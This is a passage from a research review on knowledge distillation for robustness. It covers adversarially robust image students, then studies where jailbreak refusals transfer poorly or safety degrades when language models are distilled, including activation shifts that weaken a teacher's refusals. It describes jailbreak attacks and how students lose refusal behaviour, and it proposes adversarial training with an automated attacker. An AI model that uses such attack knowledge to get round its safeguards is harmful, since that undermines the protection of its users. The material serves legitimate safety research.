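The method weights the teachers separately for each image. If $\text{conf}_{\text{adv}}$ and $\text{conf}_{\text{clean}}$ are the highest probabilities that the adversarial and clean teachers give any class, the adversarial teacher's weight is

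$$w_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(\rho-\tau)}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\text{conf}_{\text{adv}}}{\text{conf}_{\text{clean}}},$$

and the clean teacher gets the rest. Here $\lambda$ sets how sharply the weight responds to confidence, and $\tau$ is an offset. Suppose $\lambda=5$, $\tau=0.5$ and the clean teacher's confidence is 0.9. The adversarial teacher's weight is then 0.70 if its own confidence is 0.6, and 0.30 if its confidence is 0.3. SAAD does the reverse, giving an image less weight when its teacher is confident.

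The table compares students distilled from both teachers with students distilled from the adversarial teacher alone. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD attacks, and each figure is an average of three runs.

| Student | Clean, one teacher (%) | Clean, two (%) | Robust at 1/255, one (%) | Robust at 1/255, two (%) | Robust at 3/255, one (%) | Robust at 3/255, two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
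| ViT-B/32 | 61.84 | 63.48 | 49.00 | 49.34 | 22.72 | 22.24 |
| ViT-B/32, few parameters trained | 43.24 | 45.76 | 22.46 | 23.06 | 2.74 | 2.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.92 | 46.56 | 23.92 | 25.36 | 4.04 | 4.28 |
| ResNet-101 | 45.84 | 49.48 | 20.44 | 27.30 | 2.26 | 4.78 |

Only the ResNet-101 student became much more robust. The paper's headline result is a gain of 4.32 points for ViT-B/32, from 45.02% to 49.34%, but the single-teacher student scores 49.00% in the paper's results table, so the gain over that student is 0.34 points. The headline gain in zero-shot accuracy similarly falls from 3.5 points to 0.7.

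The clean teacher mostly adds clean accuracy, and giving it too much weight lowers robust accuracy. On ViT-B/32 at 2/255, weighting the two teachers equally raised clean accuracy from 61.96% to 72.14% but cut robust accuracy from 34.56% to 11.54%. Weighting them six to one in favour of the adversarial teacher gave 63.88% clean and 34.42% robust accuracy, about as good as the confidence rule's 63.48% and 34.78%.

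*MMT-ARD* does not compare its pair of teachers with a single stronger one. It also does not test more or less robust networks as the adversarial teacher, and its tables do not give the teachers' robust accuracy. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether a more robust teacher would help. They also rely on PGD, which greatly overstated the robustness of a CLIP student in the earlier work on proxy robustness.

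### Refusals copied from o1-mini

Attacks on language models are usually jailbreaks, prompts written to get answers that the model was safety-trained to refuse. Researchers measure robustness by the attack success rate, the share of these prompts that get an unsafe answer, so a lower rate is better.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to transfer the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini to smaller open models. They collected o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 attack prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three students on the text. They used LoRA, which freezes a model and trains small added matrices. Here the matrices had about 0.5% as many parameters as the model. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts in ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese, which were absent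 from the training data. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (for example, incoherent).

The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. The table gives the students' attack success rates.

| Student | Before (%) | After, main run (%) | After, mean of 4 or 5 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 12.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 19.7 |
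| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 |

All three students became less safe in the main run, but the repeat runs confirm this only for Gemma and Qwen. (Zhang and colleagues report a mean of 12.73% for Llama, but the four runs they list average 12.4%.) Llama's share of safe answers still fell, from 77.3% to an average of 73.4%, as invalid answers became more common.

A lack of capacity doesn't explain the harm, because three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points. LoRA doesn't explain it either, because training all of Gemma's parameters gave 19.8%.

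Zhang and colleagues suggest three causes that may act together:

- Many of o1-mini's answers discuss the sensitive topic at length without becoming unsafe. A language model that sorted the answers put 33.1% in this "boundary" group and 57.2% in a group of simple refusals. Students may learn to engage with the topic without learning where to stop.
- The student may amplify the teacher's occasional unsafe answers.
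- Fine-tuning on a narrow task may make the student forget earlier training. Accuracy on school-level maths problems fell by 5 to 8 points in all three students.

They tested the first of these by training only on the simple refusals. Attack success fell to 5.9% for Llama and 4.0% for Qwen, making both safer than before distillation. Gemma's fell to 12.0%, still worse than its original 5.0%. Maths scores stayed low, so general forgetting can't be the main reason that Llama and Qwen became less safe.

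The content of the answers evidently matters, but the test doesn't prove that the boundary answers did the damage. The filter also removed the 9.7% of answers that fitted neither group, a category that includes unsafe and irrelevant ones, and it cut the training set by over 40% in total. Removing only the boundary answers, and separately removing the same number at random, would show which change helped. The idea that students amplify a teacher's weaknesses remains untested, because there was only one teacher.

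### Why refusal copying is a looser case

The o1-mini result looks like the failures on CIFAR-10, but the training differed. The CIFAR-10 students started from random parameters and had no robustness to lose, while the language models had already learned to refuse, and fine-tuning could damage that ability. The right baseline would be the same student after similar fine-tuning without o1-mini's answers, but Zhang and colleagues compare only with the student before fine-tuning.

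The students also copied text instead of probabilities, because o1-mini's probabilities aren't available. Text gives the student only one hard label per token, so it omits all the information in the teacher's uncertainty, which seems to matter a lot for image classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues used a fixed list of prompts and did not attack the student during training, so it never had to correct its latest weaknesses.

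Matching a teacher's probabilities doesn't by itself prevent a student from losing safety. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained three safety-trained students on harmless instructions, half from reference answers and half by matching a larger teacher's probabilities. With ordinary chat formatting, attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 12.2% to 39.8% for a Llama student, from 11.6% to 19.6% for Gemma and from 17.7% to 30.8% for Qwen. Fine-tuning on the reference answers alone gave 22.5%, 13.3% and 31.9%. Distillation therefore reduced safety more than fine-tuning did for Llama and Gemma, and about as much for Qwen. The study used only one teacher per model family, so the results don't show whether a safer teacher would have done less damage.

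### Language-model studies with several teachers

Several 2026 studies do vary the teacher. In the best controlled, *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened a teacher's refusals by shifting its internal activations in five steps of increasing strength. They collected the teacher's answers to harmless prompts at each step, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on each set of answers. Size, architecture and prompts stayed the same, so the teachers differed only in their internal state. The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful requests.

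| Strength of the shift | Qwen2.5 teacher (%) | Its student (%) | Llama-2 teacher (%) | Its student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 23 | 12 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 59 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 83 | 41 | 94 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 92 | 60 | 97 | 33 |

Less safe teachers produced less safe students, even though the prompts were all harmless. The Llama students, though, barely changed until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals. This resembles the results with weak image teachers, where better adversarial training of the teacher helped the student. But the experiment didn't compare very safe teachers, since the best teacher was the model the student started from. König and colleagues also note that they didn't test shifts in random directions, which would show whether any disturbance of the teacher does similar harm.

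*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) is closer to the RobustBench comparisons. It paired seven teachers of up to 70 billion parameters with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion, and trained the students on the teachers' written reasoning about harmful prompts. Larger teachers gave fewer unsafe answers to the training prompts, but larger or safer teachers didn't consistently produce safer students. One reason may be that a filter removed unsafe answers before training, which would hide much of the difference between safe and unsafe teachers.

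A teacher can be useful even on prompts that defeat it. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 explanations of why a prompt was dangerous, each followed by a refusal. They chose prompts that had already drawn unsafe answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the teachers. Training on DeepSeek-V3.2's explanations still cut attack success on HarmBench from 79.75% to 14.25%, compared with 51.25% for explanations from a Qwen3 model of 235 billion parameters and 76.75% for the student's own. DeepSeek-V3.2 could teach the student because it was now told in its instructions that the prompt was an attack. A teacher's robustness in normal use is therefore separate from the quality of its training labels, as it is for image classifiers.

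How researchers collect the answers can matter as much as which model writes them. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had students write their own refusals after an instruction saying that the prompt was harmful. For Qwen3-8B, this lowered attack success on HarmBench from 35.05% to 9.14%, while training on data from the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 41.20%. The DeepSeek data came from an earlier method without that instruction, so the comparison is unfair to the larger teacher. Using larger models from the student's own family with the instruction didn't consistently improve the balance between safety and reasoning. Shen and colleagues tried *ThinkSafe* on their 7-billion-parameter student, which reached 48.00%, much better than the 76.75% from its own explanations.

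Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, use a method closer to adversarial distillation. The student writes an answer, and a teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at every point in it. This corrects the student where it goes wrong, much as AdaAD queries the teacher on the student's attacked image. It worked better than training on text the teacher wrote. The teacher had only 1.7 billion parameters but had learned safety from the start of its training. "Robustness" here means staying safe through later fine-tuning, which raised attack success by 5.00 points for a student of the same size trained this way, compared with 11.58 points after ordinary safety training. The method also improved students of 3 and 8 billion parameters, so a useful teacher can be smaller than its student.

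### What a fair test would need

None of these studies tests whether a more robust language model produces a more robust student. A fair test would give copies of one base model different amounts of safety training, to produce perhaps five teachers of equal size with clearly different attack success rates. The activation shifts that König and colleagues used could produce additional, weaker teachers. Each teacher would then train the same student, a base model that hasn't yet learned to refuse, with several random seeds.

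During training, an automated attacker would search for new prompts that work against the current student, with a fixed limit on attempts serving as the perturbation budget. The student would answer those prompts and learn to match the teacher's probabilities on its answers. A control student would face the same attacks but learn from fixed refusals, like an image classifier trained adversarially without a teacher.

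The final test should use new attacks aimed at each trained student. It should also count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. Recording each teacher's entropy on the attack prompts would show whether confidence predicts failure in language models too. Softening the most confident teacher's probabilities, with everything else fixed, would then test whether confidence causes the failure.
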